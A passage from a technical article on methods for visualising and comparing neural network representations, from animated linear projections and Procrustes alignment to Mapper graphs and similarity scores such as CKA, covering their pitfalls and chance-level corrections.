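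The same events are hard to find in the t-SNE and UMAP plots. Activations changed for only some of the inputs between epochs 13 and 14, but all the dots moved a lot. On close inspection, the 1s form a cluster at the bottom of the UMAP plot at epoch 13 and a sort of tentacle at epoch 14. Both methods also produced quite different plots from one epoch to the next between epochs 30 and 99, although the network had begun to settle by epoch 30.

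Li, Zhao and Scheidegger also tried Dynamic t-SNE, which Rauber, Falcão and Telea had introduced in 2016 for this kind of sequence. It plots all the stages together and adds a penalty for movement to t-SNE's usual objective. Up to a constant factor, it minimises

Σₜ KL(t) + λ Σₜ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ(t+1) − yᵢ(t)‖²,

where KL(t) is the ordinary t-SNE divergence at stage t and yᵢ(t) is the position of dot i. This reduces the random jumps, but in the MNIST plots the late learning of 1s and 7s was still hard to notice. The penalty applies to all movement, including movement that reflects real learning. If λ is very large, every stage gets nearly the same picture, and if it is very small, the arbitrary movement returns. Cantareira and colleagues add that Dynamic t-SNE inherits t-SNE's misleading cluster shapes and distances.

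The MNIST case demonstrates the principle well, but it is one small network, and the authors judged the plots by eye, already knowing what had happened. The error curves for individual digits had also shown it, without any plot of activations. The linear view is more useful when nobody has thought of the right curve to draw. In another example, the authors gradually altered 89 images of 8s until the network classified them as 0s. In the final layer, the altered 8s ended up with the real 0s. One step earlier in the network, they stayed close to the boundary between the two classes and formed a plane of their own.

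### Where the linear view stops working

The final layer of these networks has only ten dimensions, and each axis corresponds to one class. Another network trained on the same ten classes has the same ten axes, because reordering the outputs would change its answers. We can therefore compare the final layers of two classifiers in one fixed view, however different their hidden layers are.

Hidden layers are much wider. Projecting two points in d dimensions onto a random plane keeps, on average, 2/d of the squared distance between them, which is 20% in ten dimensions and 0.05% in 4,096. Suppose two classes are 10 apart and have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In a typical frame of the tour, the gap between them is about 4.5 in ten dimensions but only 0.22 in 4,096, while the spread within each class is still 1. Almost every frame in 4,096 dimensions would therefore show the classes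 as a single blur. Specifying a plane takes 16 numbers in ten dimensions and 8,188 in 4,096, so the tour has almost no chance of reaching a good view of such a wide layer.

One way around this is to choose the views, as Hoyt and Owen did with their class-specific axes and guided tour. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger suggest first reducing the layer to fewer dimensions with a non-linear method, then touring the result. But the reduction might bring back a problem that the tour avoids, where changing some inputs moves all the points.

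Comparing one layer with the next is also difficult, even within one network. Suppose a layer has two units, and the next layer reverses both signs. On the same axes, every point crosses to the opposite side of the plot, although the points' arrangement is unchanged. The article matches the layers using the fact that any table of weights is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The tour already rotates the data, so it can include both rotations in its own and show only the stretch. With the layers matched, the article traces the separation of shoes from other clothing in Fashion-MNIST back to layer 5.

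They assume that rotations matter much less than stretches. But in a ReLU network, part of the stretch is arbitrary too, because we can rescale any unit. They also matched the convolutional layers by writing out their full weight tables, which takes a lot of computing resources in large networks, and they did not solve the problem of branching layers.

Two separate networks have no weights between them, so we can't use this method on them. If one hidden layer has 1,000 units and the other has 4,096, we also can't apply the same projection to both, because a projection needs a pair of weights for every unit. Adding 3,096 columns of zeros to the smaller table makes the sizes equal but doesn't show which units or directions correspond. For that, we need to transform one representation to match the other, as *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) does.

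## Aligning representations before drawing them together

If two networks have processed the same inputs, we can rotate one network's representation to bring it as close as possible to the other's, then plot both on the same axes. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation. We can also use it to compare two runs of t-SNE.

### Finding the best rotation

Put the two representations in tables X and Y, with the same inputs in the same order, and subtract each column's average. We want the table Q that minimises

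‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, which include reordering the units. None of these changes a distance within X, so the alignment can't make two classes in the first network look closer together or farther apart than they are.

Multiplying out the square gives

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

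where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so we need to make that trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace is then tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when Z changes nothing. This happens when

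Q = UVᵀ.

Here is an example with four photographs and two networks of two units each:

| Photograph | First network | Second network | First network, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Truck | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Beach | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Forest | (0, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |

XᵀY has the rows (0, 8) and (−6, 0). Σ has 8 and 6 on its diagonal, and Q has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. Before the rotation, the squared distances between each photograph's two positions add up to 36. Afterwards they add up to 8. All of the remaining 8 comes from the beach and forest photographs, which are three times as far apart in the second network as in the first.

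That remainder may be a real difference between the networks, but it may also come from the scaling of a ReLU unit, which Procrustes alignment does not undo. Multiplying a whole table by ten doesn't change Q but does change the remainder, so it helps to scale both tables to the same total size first.

The method requires both tables to have the same inputs in the same order. If someone sorted one table differently, the program would still return a rotation, but it would be based on mismatched inputs, such as a cat paired with a truck. We can't use the method to align a network's activations for cats with its activations for dogs, because no photograph of a cat corresponds to a particular photograph of a dog. Language models that split text into different tokens also lack matching rows, unless we use one vector per sentence.

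The two tables of activations may have different numbers of columns. Saha and colleagues add columns of zeros to the narrower table, which leaves the distances between its points unchanged. The rotation can then turn those points into any directions of the wider space. The alternative is to reduce both tables to the same number of columns first, which can lose information.

### How unrelated tables can match

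If W could be any table of weights instead of only a rotation, it could apply the stretch needed to remove the remainder in the example. But with 100 inputs and 768 units, the equation XW = Y normally has an exact solution even if Y consists of random numbers, for the same reason that a linear classifier could separate coin-toss labels perfectly.

Rotations are safer, but they can still make unrelated representations appear to match. Suppose X and Y each have 100 rows, all independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Within each table, the rows have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other. The two sets therefore have almost the same shape, and a rotation can closely align them however the rows are paired. The best rotation removes more than 99% of the total squared distance between paired rows. With 45,000 rows in each table, it removes only about a quarter.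 In both cases, the rotation brings new pairs of random vectors no closer together on average.

We should therefore calculate the alignment from some of the inputs and judge it on others. Two further checks are useful:

- Shuffle the rows of one table and repeat the whole procedure. The result shows how good a match the method produces without any true correspondence.
- Repeat the procedure with untrained networks. These preserve some of the similarity between the input images, so they may match each other well although they have learned nothing.

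In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image networks separately on different views of the same scenes. They fitted a linear map between the networks on one set of paired views, then measured how much of the second network's variance it predicted on other pairs. They allowed stretches as well as rotations because any invertible linear map leaves their training objective unchanged once its error is zero. They concluded that the networks differed by little more than a rotation. A classifier trained on one network can work on the other after the map is applied to its weights, which tests more than whether plots of the two networks look alike. But they warn that this can fail if the map doesn't hold for new data or loses a feature the classifier depends on.

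### One space for many networks

With 20 networks there are 190 pairs, and aligning each pair separately would not give a common set of axes. Saha, He and Khosla instead align all the networks to a shared average, which they call a barycentre:

1. Add zero columns until all tables have the same width, and take the average of the tables as a starting template.
2. Rotate each table to fit the template as closely as possible.
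3. Replace the template with the average of the rotated tables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the template hardly changes.

Each round reduces the total squared distance to the template, although the final arrangement may not be the best possible one. The rotations can then be used to place new inputs in the shared space.

For 21 image networks, Saha and colleagues calculated the rotations from 45,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 5,000. They took each test photograph's position in one network and checked whether the nearest position in another network belonged to the same photograph. It did in 64% to 87% of cases, depending on the network, compared with 0.02% by chance. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent difference between the networks was only a rotation. The aligned networks still differed, with a correlation of only about 0.35 to 0.53 between corresponding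 coordinates. A photograph can be matched correctly even when its two positions are fairly far apart, because the correct position only has to be nearer than those of the other 4,999 photographs.

They also aligned two image networks with two language models, using 800 photographs and their captions. A close fit on those pairs would have meant little, because the language models have thousands of units. But on 200 other pairs, the nearest photograph to a caption was the right one 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model trained on matched images and captions. CLIP was clearly better at finding the right caption for a photograph, with 58.0% against 41.5%.

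A shared space also lets us compare networks one input at a time. The agreement score for an input is the average cosine similarity between its aligned vectors over all pairs of networks. Photographs with high scores tended to be typical examples of their category, and those with low scores were often cluttered or ambiguous. The networks also agreed more often on the labels of high-scoring photographs. Among sentences, everyday descriptions, such as somebody sitting in a chair, scored highest, while technical statements and fragments of web pages scored lowest. These scores are more informative than two plots side by side, where a reader can't tell whether one photograph has moved or all the others have.

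As a control, Saha and colleagues calculated the same scores from randomly initialised networks. For photographs, these were largely uncorrelated with the scores from trained networks, so the pattern of agreement depends on training. For sentences, the correlation was weak but positive. The control measures which inputs the networks agree on, so it doesn't show how well untrained networks would find the matching photograph.

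A more serious limitation appeared when they left a whole category out of the photographs used for the alignment. That category's agreement scores were then largely uncorrelated with its scores when it was included. A plausible reason is that the remaining photographs hardly vary in the directions that distinguish one bird from another, so XᵀY contains little information about those directions and the rotation there is almost arbitrary. If someone aligns two language models on ordinary requests and then plots harmful requests in the shared space, a difference between the models may only reflect a poorly fitted rotation.

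### Drawing the aligned points

After alignment, somebody still has to choose two coordinates to plot. A plot of only the vertical coordinate in the example would show the two networks in perfect agreement, because the beach and the forest differ only horizontally. With thousands of coordinates, a plot of two can omit most of the disagreement.

The simplest method is to stack the aligned tables, run PCA once and plot both networks on the resulting axes. Points on a PCA plot are at least as far apart in the full data as they appear, so points that overlap on the plot may still be far apart. Running t-SNE or UMAP on the stacked table can turn a small remaining difference between the networks into two separate clusters.

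Large layers add a practical problem, because the time needed to find Q grows with the cube of the number of columns. A convolutional layer can have hundreds of thousands of units. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, by Li and Scheidegger, therefore presents a tool that reduces each layer before aligning it:

1. Average the activations over neighbouring positions in the image, which leaves tens of thousands of numbers per photograph.
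2. Run UMAP separately on each layer, with 15 output dimensions instead of two.
3. Align the two 15-dimensional results with Procrustes.
4. Show them side by side with the Grand Tour, the rotating animation, so that dragging a group of points in one view turns both views together.

Li and Scheidegger chose 15 dimensions as a compromise between fidelity and speed. For one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, UMAP's error fell sharply between two and four dimensions and levelled off at about eight. For the network's 1,000 output probabilities, the error was still falling at 19 dimensions. Two dimensions were clearly too few in both cases, even by UMAP's own measure.

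They compared a middle layer of GoogLeNet with one of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Dogs, food, vehicles, and a group of insects and snakes appeared in matching places. Electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet but were more scattered in ResNet-50. The two layers had a similarity score of 0.810, where 1 means that one set of points is a rotated and resized copy of the other. Unrelated random tables with 15 columns and tens of thousands of rows, one per photograph, would score close to 0, so the fitting alone does not explain the overall resemblance.

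The tool can also track groups of photographs across the layers of one network. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, pictures of dogs with people lay near other pictures of people, but in a later layer they lay near other pictures of dogs. Pictures of people holding fish moved near other pictures of fish only in the penultimate layer.

The GoogLeNet cluster is weaker evidence than the overall score. The alignment uses UMAP's coordinates, so a cluster that appears in only one view may come from the network or from UMAP. If UMAP places two distant groups differently in its two runs, a rotation can't correct that, because it turns the whole arrangement at once. Li and Scheidegger checked the similarity scores on four small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Scores from the UMAP coordinates had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with scores that another method, CKA, gave for the original activations. This supports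 the tool's ranking of which layers are alike, but it doesn't test individual clusters. To test those, we could run UMAP on GoogLeNet with several seeds and compare the silhouette scores of the same photographs in the full activation spaces of both networks.

### Following neighbours from one space to another

For *Emblaze*, Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) interviewed nine people who work with such vectors in fields such as language, vision and biology. All nine had used methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, but many doubted them. Two worried that non-linear methods create false clusters, and another pointed out that a good model can produce a poorly clustered plot. One found t-SNE useful mainly when a model had already learned what they wanted, because they could already interpret the clusters. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these doubts are, but the doubts match the known failures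 of the methods.

Emblaze, the tool that came out of these interviews, replaces the side-by-side plots with one animated plot. Each dot moves from its position in one space to its position in the other, and the user can stop the animation halfway. A display called Star Trail highlights inputs that are near a selected group in the full space and whose neighbours change most. Sivaraman and colleagues demonstrated Emblaze on vectors for 50,000 words, learned from three collections of text. When they selected words about winemaking, the neighbours from Twitter included more words about wine as a pastime, such as "tastings" and "Sonoma".

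The lists of neighbours are better evidence than the movement of the dots. We can find a word's nearest neighbours in each full space and compare the two lists without aligning or flattening the spaces. The animation helps a user decide where to look, but it may show a dot moving a long way when its neighbours have hardly changed, because the plotting method has moved the whole group.

Emblaze can also compare plots of the same vectors made with different methods, settings or seeds. These comparisons show how much the dots move when the network hasn't changed, which is a useful baseline for comparing networks.

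### Graphs of overlapping clusters

A Mapper graph does not give each input a position. It groups the inputs into overlapping clusters in the full space, then draws each cluster as a node and links the nodes that share inputs. Singh and colleagues introduced the method in 2007. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, applied it to activation vectors and explained it with points scattered around a circle:

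1. Choose a function, called a lens, that gives each point one number. In the example, it is the distance from the lowest point of the circle.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals, here three intervals with a 30% overlap.
3. Cluster the points that fall in each interval. The lowest interval contains one arc at the bottom of the circle, the middle interval contains separate arcs on the left and right, and the highest contains one arc at the top.
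4. Draw the four clusters as nodes and link those that have points in common. The result is a ring of four nodes, so the graph preserves the loop.

The result depends heavily on the settings. With a single interval, the whole circle would normally be one cluster and the graph a single node. If the lens were the distance from the circle's centre, each interval would contain a thin ring of points, and the graph would be a chain. Rathore and colleagues use the length of the activation vector as the lens and describe the choice of lens as an open problem. Length would be useless for vectors rescaled to the same length, as Ning and colleagues did for some of their LLaMA plots. The clustering program adds two more settings, the distance within which points count as neighbours and the number of neighbours that makes a region dense.

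Rotating a layer's activation vectors preserves their lengths and the distances between them, so the Mapper graph stays the same and the representations don't need to be aligned. Rescaling a single ReLU unit can still change the graph.

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, draw two Mapper graphs of the same inputs so that matching regions end up in similar places. For node i in one graph and node j in the other, the weight wᵢⱼ is the number of inputs they share divided by the number that belong to either. The program then chooses the positions p of the nodes to minimise

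L₁ + L₂ + λ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²,

where L₁ and L₂ make each graph readable by pulling linked nodes together and pushing others apart. If λ is 0, the program arranges the two graphs independently. Raising λ pulls matching nodes to the same place. Finally, the program moves the graphs apart and shows them side by side.

Yan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to sort words, mainly prepositions, into 57 categories of meaning, such as location and time. After two rounds of training, one region mixed two uses of "like", and the model classified 64.5% of the examples in it correctly. After six rounds, the two uses had separated and the model classified all of the examples correctly. Because the improvement in accuracy does not depend on the drawing, this result is more convincing than the graphs alone.

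In another case, they compared how CLIP represents photographs and their captions. Photographs of women standing beside fire hydrants were in the same group as photographs of women alone, but the captions for those photographs were in the same group as captions about hydrants alone. A single similarity score could have shown that the two representations differ, but not that they divide these three kinds of scene differently.

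The matching regions also depend on the program's settings. The default settings divided one connected part of the earlier BERT graph into seven regions. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the links within that graph, the seven became one. They present the regions as starting points for exploration. A count of the regions two networks share would mean little without the settings used to produce it.

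Node positions can also mislead. At a high λ, the graphs look alike partly because the program has pulled them together. We could shuffle the inputs of one graph and redraw the pair with the same λ to see how much resemblance the pull produces. One of the five researchers who tried the tool at first thought the distance between nodes showed how close the clusters were, but only the links and the contents of the nodes show this.

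### One dot for each representation

Hundreds of networks produce too many plots to inspect, even when the plots are aligned. In *Visualizing Representations*, Christopher Olah suggested plotting each representation as a single dot. For each representation, he listed the distance between every pair of inputs, which gives 499,500 distances for 1,000 images. He then treated each list as a point and reduced these points to two dimensions with a method such as t-SNE. Geoffrey Hinton called this "meta-SNE".

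The lists have the same length even if the layers have different widths, and rotating a layer or reordering its units leaves its list unchanged. The layers therefore don't need to be aligned, but they must still be given the same inputs. Each dot stands for one layer at one moment, so a whole network would appear as several dots unless we joined the lists of all its layers. Two dots are meant to lie close together if largely the same inputs are similar in both representations.

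Olah imagined watching a network move through this picture as it trains. If it moved towards earlier runs that had failed because of a poor setting, the researcher could change that setting. He also hoped to learn whether two models with comparable results work similarly inside. But two networks can be far apart in the picture and still give the same answers, like Braun and colleagues' original network and the version with elephants in its activations.

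The picture also doesn't show which inputs two networks represent differently. The distance between their lists could be the same whether they treat one class differently or all classes slightly differently. Most pairs of inputs are not close neighbours, so large distances can dominate the list. Olah suggested transforming the distances to emphasise the difference between near and far pairs. Multiplying all of a network's activations by ten also moves its dot, although the arrangement of the inputs is unchanged. Rescaling every list to the same norm prevents this, but it doesn't cancel the scaling of a single ReLU unit.

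t-SNE then distorts the arrangement of networks, as it does with inputs. Two separate groups of dots may come from networks that hardly differ, and a very unusual network may land among ordinary ones. With 31 networks and a perplexity of 30, the plot that best satisfies t-SNE's objective puts every network at the same point. Researchers comparing only a few networks can avoid these distortions by reporting the distances between the networks' lists directly.

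## Similarity scores computed in the full space

A similarity score compares two networks' representations of the same inputs without plotting them. It reduces the two tables of activations to one number, using every column. In the formulas below, X and Y are the two tables. Their rows correspond to the same n inputs in the same order, and every column has an average of zero. The tables may have different numbers of columns.

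### Four common scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, to compare species, and to compare brains with neural networks. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each table, which gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and then correlates the lists. Some researchers correlate the distances themselves and others their ranks.

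Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums, until there are as many pairs as columns in the narrower table. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Two variants are designed to reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first discards the low-variance components of each table, and PWCCA gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the layer's activations.

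Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖² is again the sum of the squares of all entries. The numerator compares every unit of one network with every unit of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The same number also comes from comparing inputs instead of units. XXᵀ is a table with n rows and n columns that contains the inner product of every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ. A variant called RBF CKA replaces the inner products with a bell curve of the distance, so that a narrow curve makes only close neighbours count. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, CKA is one of the most widely used scores.

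Neighbour overlap uses only the lists of nearest neighbours. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two tables, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

or the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. This is the same calculation as neighbour recall, with a second network in place of the plot.

### What each score ignores

All four scores stay the same if we reorder a layer's units, rotate the layer or multiply all its activations by the same number. They differ in what else they ignore. The network that distinguished animals from vehicles and outdoors from indoors is a good test case, because multiplying its second unit's activations by ten left every output unchanged. The variances of its two units were 4 and 1 before the change and 4 and 100 after it, so linear CKA between the two versions is

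(4 · 4 + 1 · 100) / (√(4² + 1²) · √(4² + 100²)) = 0.28.

The table gives every score for these two versions, with one photograph of each of the four kinds.

| Score | What else it ignores | Original against rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 |
| RSA with ranks | Any change that keeps the order of the distances | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | Nothing | 0.28 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | Any change that keeps each input's neighbours | 0.00 |
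| RSA with distances | Adding the same amount to every distance | −0.32 |

Each of these values is correct under some definition of "the same", and anyone who reports a score has chosen such a definition. The score should be 1 if two representations are the same whenever a later layer can calculate the same things from them. It should be 0 if they are the same only when they place the same photographs close together, because every photograph has a different nearest neighbour after the change.

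A similarity score cannot ignore only rotations and the scaling of single ReLU units. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, every invertible linear map combines rotations with a scaling of single units, so a score that ignores both must ignore every such map.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" proves that a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps is useless for layers with at least as many units as there are inputs in the dataset. Such a map can normally turn one of these layers' activations into any other's, so canonical correlation analysis (CCA) would find perfect correlations even if one layer's activations were replaced with random numbers.

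Kornblith and colleagues therefore argue that a score should take the size of a direction into account. Gradient descent tends to learn large directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large components. But such a score also changes under arbitrary rescaling, as the 0.28 in the table shows.

Mutual information, which measures how much information one representation contains about the other, is unaffected by invertible changes, even non-linear ones. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), mutual information correctly showed that a relabelling of discrete points had lost no information, whereas linear CKA registered the relabelling as a real difference. Kornblith and colleagues had considered mutual information and rejected it. If every layer of a network is invertible, all pairs of layers have the same mutual information, so the score can't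 distinguish an early layer from a late one.

### Matching the layers of two networks

To choose between the scores, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test with a known answer. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth.

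| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% or 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA | 1.4% or 10.6% |

Where the table has two figures, the lower one comes from averaging the correlations and the higher one from averaging their squares. Linear regression here means predicting one layer's activations from the other's and measuring the share of variance explained. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so CCA and its variants did little or no better than chance.

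This result made CKA popular, but it depends on the kind of network. In transformers, where all the layers had the same width, every score did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was slightly better than linear CKA.

Another experiment compared the layers of a single network made eight times deeper by repeating layers. CKA was very high between the last layer and more than half of the others, which suggested that those layers added almost nothing. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

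The matching test measures whether a score can distinguish layers at different depths. These layers differ a lot, so a score could pass the test easily and still miss a small difference that changes what a network does.

### Large features hide small ones

Suppose two networks have a feature in common, with a variance of 100. Each also has a second feature with a variance of 1, and these second features are unrelated to each other and to the shared one. Linear CKA multiplies the variances of matching directions, so the score is

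(100 · 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999.

CKA would therefore rate the networks as nearly identical, even if the small feature distinguishes cats from dogs in one network and day from night in the other. The average squared correlation from CCA is 0.5, because only one of the two features matches.

The effect is stronger in CKA than in PCA. A feature with 100 times the variance counts 10,000 times as much in CKA, because CKA multiplies variances together. If two networks shared one such feature, and each also had 100 small features unrelated to the other network's, the shared feature would have only half of each network's variance, but CKA would be 0.99. Lampinen and colleagues found that simple features often take up more variance than complex ones, so a high CKA may mean only that two networks have learned the same simple features.

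Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in real language models. They deleted the principal components of BERT's 768-unit last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they scored the reduced layer's similarity to the original and trained a linear classifier on the reduced layer to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the measured difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights.

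| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any components were deleted, and guessing would give 50%. CKA did not detect a difference until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The Procrustes distance in the table is the difference that remains between two representations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

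PWCCA was the most sensitive score here, but it also picks up differences that hardly matter. When measured with PWCCA, though not with CKA, the seventh layers of two copies of BERT were farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own copy.

Ding and colleagues replaced these intuitive tests with a more general one. They collected representations that differ in depth, random start or number of components, and measured how far each was from a reference, by the score and by the accuracy of a classifier. A good score should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracies do. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, whereas CKA and the CCA scores each had clear weaknesses. Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted how differently two networks would perform on unusual inputs. They sometimes did, but on one collection of networks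 no score did significantly better than chance.

These tests assume that accuracy is the right standard, but a linear classifier can use information that the network itself ignores. Researchers with other purposes might need a different standard. *ReSi* (2024) provides tests in which the correct answer is known by other means, along with the trained models and code, so researchers can try several scores before choosing one. No score has done best on all of its tests. Yan and colleagues conclude from the surveys and benchmarks so far that no single score captures every aspect of similarity.

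### Moving a few points

CKA can also be very low for two representations that are almost the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens if we copy a representation and move some of the points in the copy a long way in one direction. If we move a single point x farther and farther, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

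[1/(n − 1)] · [‖x‖² / average squared length] · √D.

D is the effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. It is 20 if 20 directions share the variance equally. When one typical image out of 10,000 moves and the effective dimension is 20, the limit is 4.47/9,999, or about 0.0004. CKA would indicate almost no similarity, even though the other 9,999 images haven't moved.

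That is the limiting case, and a moderate outlier lowers CKA much less. In the same example, suppose the image moves in a direction in which the others don't vary. CKA is still 0.7 when the image is about 47 times as far from the centre as a typical image, and it falls to 0.1 when the image is about 150 times as far. Few photographs are likely to be that extreme, but the first token of a passage in a language model can be.

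An outlier that appears in both representations instead pushes CKA towards 1, regardless of the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which Nguyen and colleagues traced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images that shared certain characteristics. A simple precaution is to recalculate the score without the inputs that have the largest activation vectors.

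The theorem also covers moving whole classes. The network in the earlier example distinguishes cats from dogs by a direction with little variance. As we move the activations for all the dogs farther along the brightness direction, CKA with the original representation approaches 0.009, but the output doesn't change, and the same plane still separates the classes with the same margin.

Davari and colleagues also showed that optimisation can raise or lower CKA to a chosen value without substantially changing what the networks do. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units is enough to make CKA approach zero for two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose two networks each have two unrelated features of equal variance. If one network has ten copies of the unit for the first feature and the other has ten copies of the unit for the second, with each copy's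 outgoing weights divided by the number of copies to keep the output the same, CKA is 0.20. With 100 copies, it is 0.02.

Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also has strong random noise in many dimensions. CKA then falls to the order of √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of directions the original representation occupies and n is the number of inputs. For ten directions and 1,000 inputs, that would be roughly 0.1. Neighbour overlap is more robust as long as the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, because the order of the neighbours then stays the same.

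### Scores expected by chance

Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, can have a seemingly high CKA of 0.8 because the rows within each table are almost at right angles to each other.

As with alignment, shuffling the rows of one table shows what to expect by chance. For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1),

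where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two tables, calculated from the same inputs. With 1,024 inputs, it is only 2% if both effective dimensions are 20, but 80% for the random tables, whose effective dimension is about 819. Chance therefore matters most for layers whose variance is spread over many directions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that comparisons between models of different sizes can be unfair because, at a fixed number of inputs, the chance level of CKA tends to rise with layer width. This makes wider models look more alike. For k neighbours among n inputs, the chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks learn more similar representations, and a rising chance level could explain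 part of that pattern.

Researchers often score every pair of layers, one from each model, and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with the same procedure:

1. Calculate the score for all pairs of layers and take the highest.
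2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and take the highest score again.
3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the results exceed.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. In tests on unrelated random data, the corrected scores stayed at zero for all widths and depths. For CKA, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a formula that corrects the bias directly, and Gröger and colleagues got closely matching results by shuffling. Shuffling works only if the inputs are interchangeable. If several inputs are frames of the same video, for example, the shuffles have to preserve those groups.

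Scores also vary with the sample of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) calculated CKA between image models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet. With 10,000 images per subset, linear CKA was stable for all pairs of models. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, because it depends on the details of individual neighbourhoods.

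A larger sample doesn't help if the inputs are confounded. Suppose every cow in a collection of images stands on grass and every boat floats on water. A network that represents only the object and a network that represents only the background then produce the same distances between images, and CKA is 1. If we add cows on water and boats on grass until all four combinations are equally common, CKA drops to 0.

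### Do networks converge on one representation?

These corrections affect a prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between models of images and models of text. In their view, the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between image models and language models rose with the language models' ability.

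Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, 12 language models and 17 image models, which makes 204 pairs of models. The layers had between about a fifth as many units as there were inputs and eight times as many. For each score, they measured how strongly it rose with the ability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, corrected |
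|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They conclude that the models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but that most of the apparent convergence in overall shape came from the models' width and depth. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models did not seem to agree on the distances between neighbours, since RBF CKA with a narrow curve showed no similarity after correction. A comparison of language models with video models gave much the same results.

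The trend in neighbour overlap is good evidence for some convergence, because the correction hardly changed it. It is weaker evidence that all networks are approaching a single representation, because overlap can be far above its chance level of 1% even if most neighbours still differ, and a correlation measures only whether the overlap grows. The corrected correlations for the other scores are also well above zero, so the results don't rule out some convergence in overall shape.

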